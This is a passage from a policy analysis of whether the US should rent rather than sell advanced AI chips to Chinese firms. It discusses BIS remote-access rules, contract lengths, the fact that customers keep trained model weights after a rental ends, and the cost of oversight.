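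Chinese customers might accept those terms if they had no alternative. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for chips bound for data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, about as much as 760 H200s. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as data centres in third countries. Tan had predicted that restricting only data centres in third countries would encourage Chinese companies to consider American ones.

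However, Washington may lack the powers that the renting proposal assumes. When Nvidia sells chips to an American data centre, no export takes place, so BIS has few ways to control who uses them. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed by May 2026, would change this by treating remote access as an export. Without such a law, the decision to cut off a customer might rest largely with a company that earns money from that customer.

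### What a cut-off can't take back

Rented chips train models just as well as owned ones. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. After training, the customer can download the weights and run the model elsewhere. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ending the rental then would prevent the next training run, but the customer would keep the finished model.

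RAND also argues that every rental renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas owners replace their chips only every three to four years. But Tan reports that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved compute on contracts of five to seven years. On those terms, renewals would come up less often than replacements, so the leverage would have to come from the threat to break a contract early. Tan warns that the United States can carry out this threat only once, because customers who suddenly lose their computing power won't build their business on American data centres again.

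Oversight is also expensive. A Chinese lab can hide behind a shell company, disguise its location or split its work among several providers so that each sees only part of it. BIS already struggles to police hardware exports, so cloud companies would have to do most of the checking and pay for it. Tan suggests focusing on blacklisted companies and auditing only customers above a compute threshold. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary businesses might miss a customer the size of INF Tech, but its 2,300 Blackwells are far too few to train a new leading model.

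Large hardware sales also undermine the security benefits of renting, as AI Frontiers points out, because a buyer can avoid oversight by owning the chips. Moolenaar's version has this problem because it sets the same performance limit for rented and sold chips. A Chinese lab would have little reason to rent under supervision if it could buy an equally good chip and use it unobserved. To make renting attractive, Washington would have to allow fewer sales or allow better chips, such as Blackwells, to be rented. But renting out Blackwells would give Chinese labs the computing power that export controls are meant to deny them, for as long as Washington left the chips switched on.
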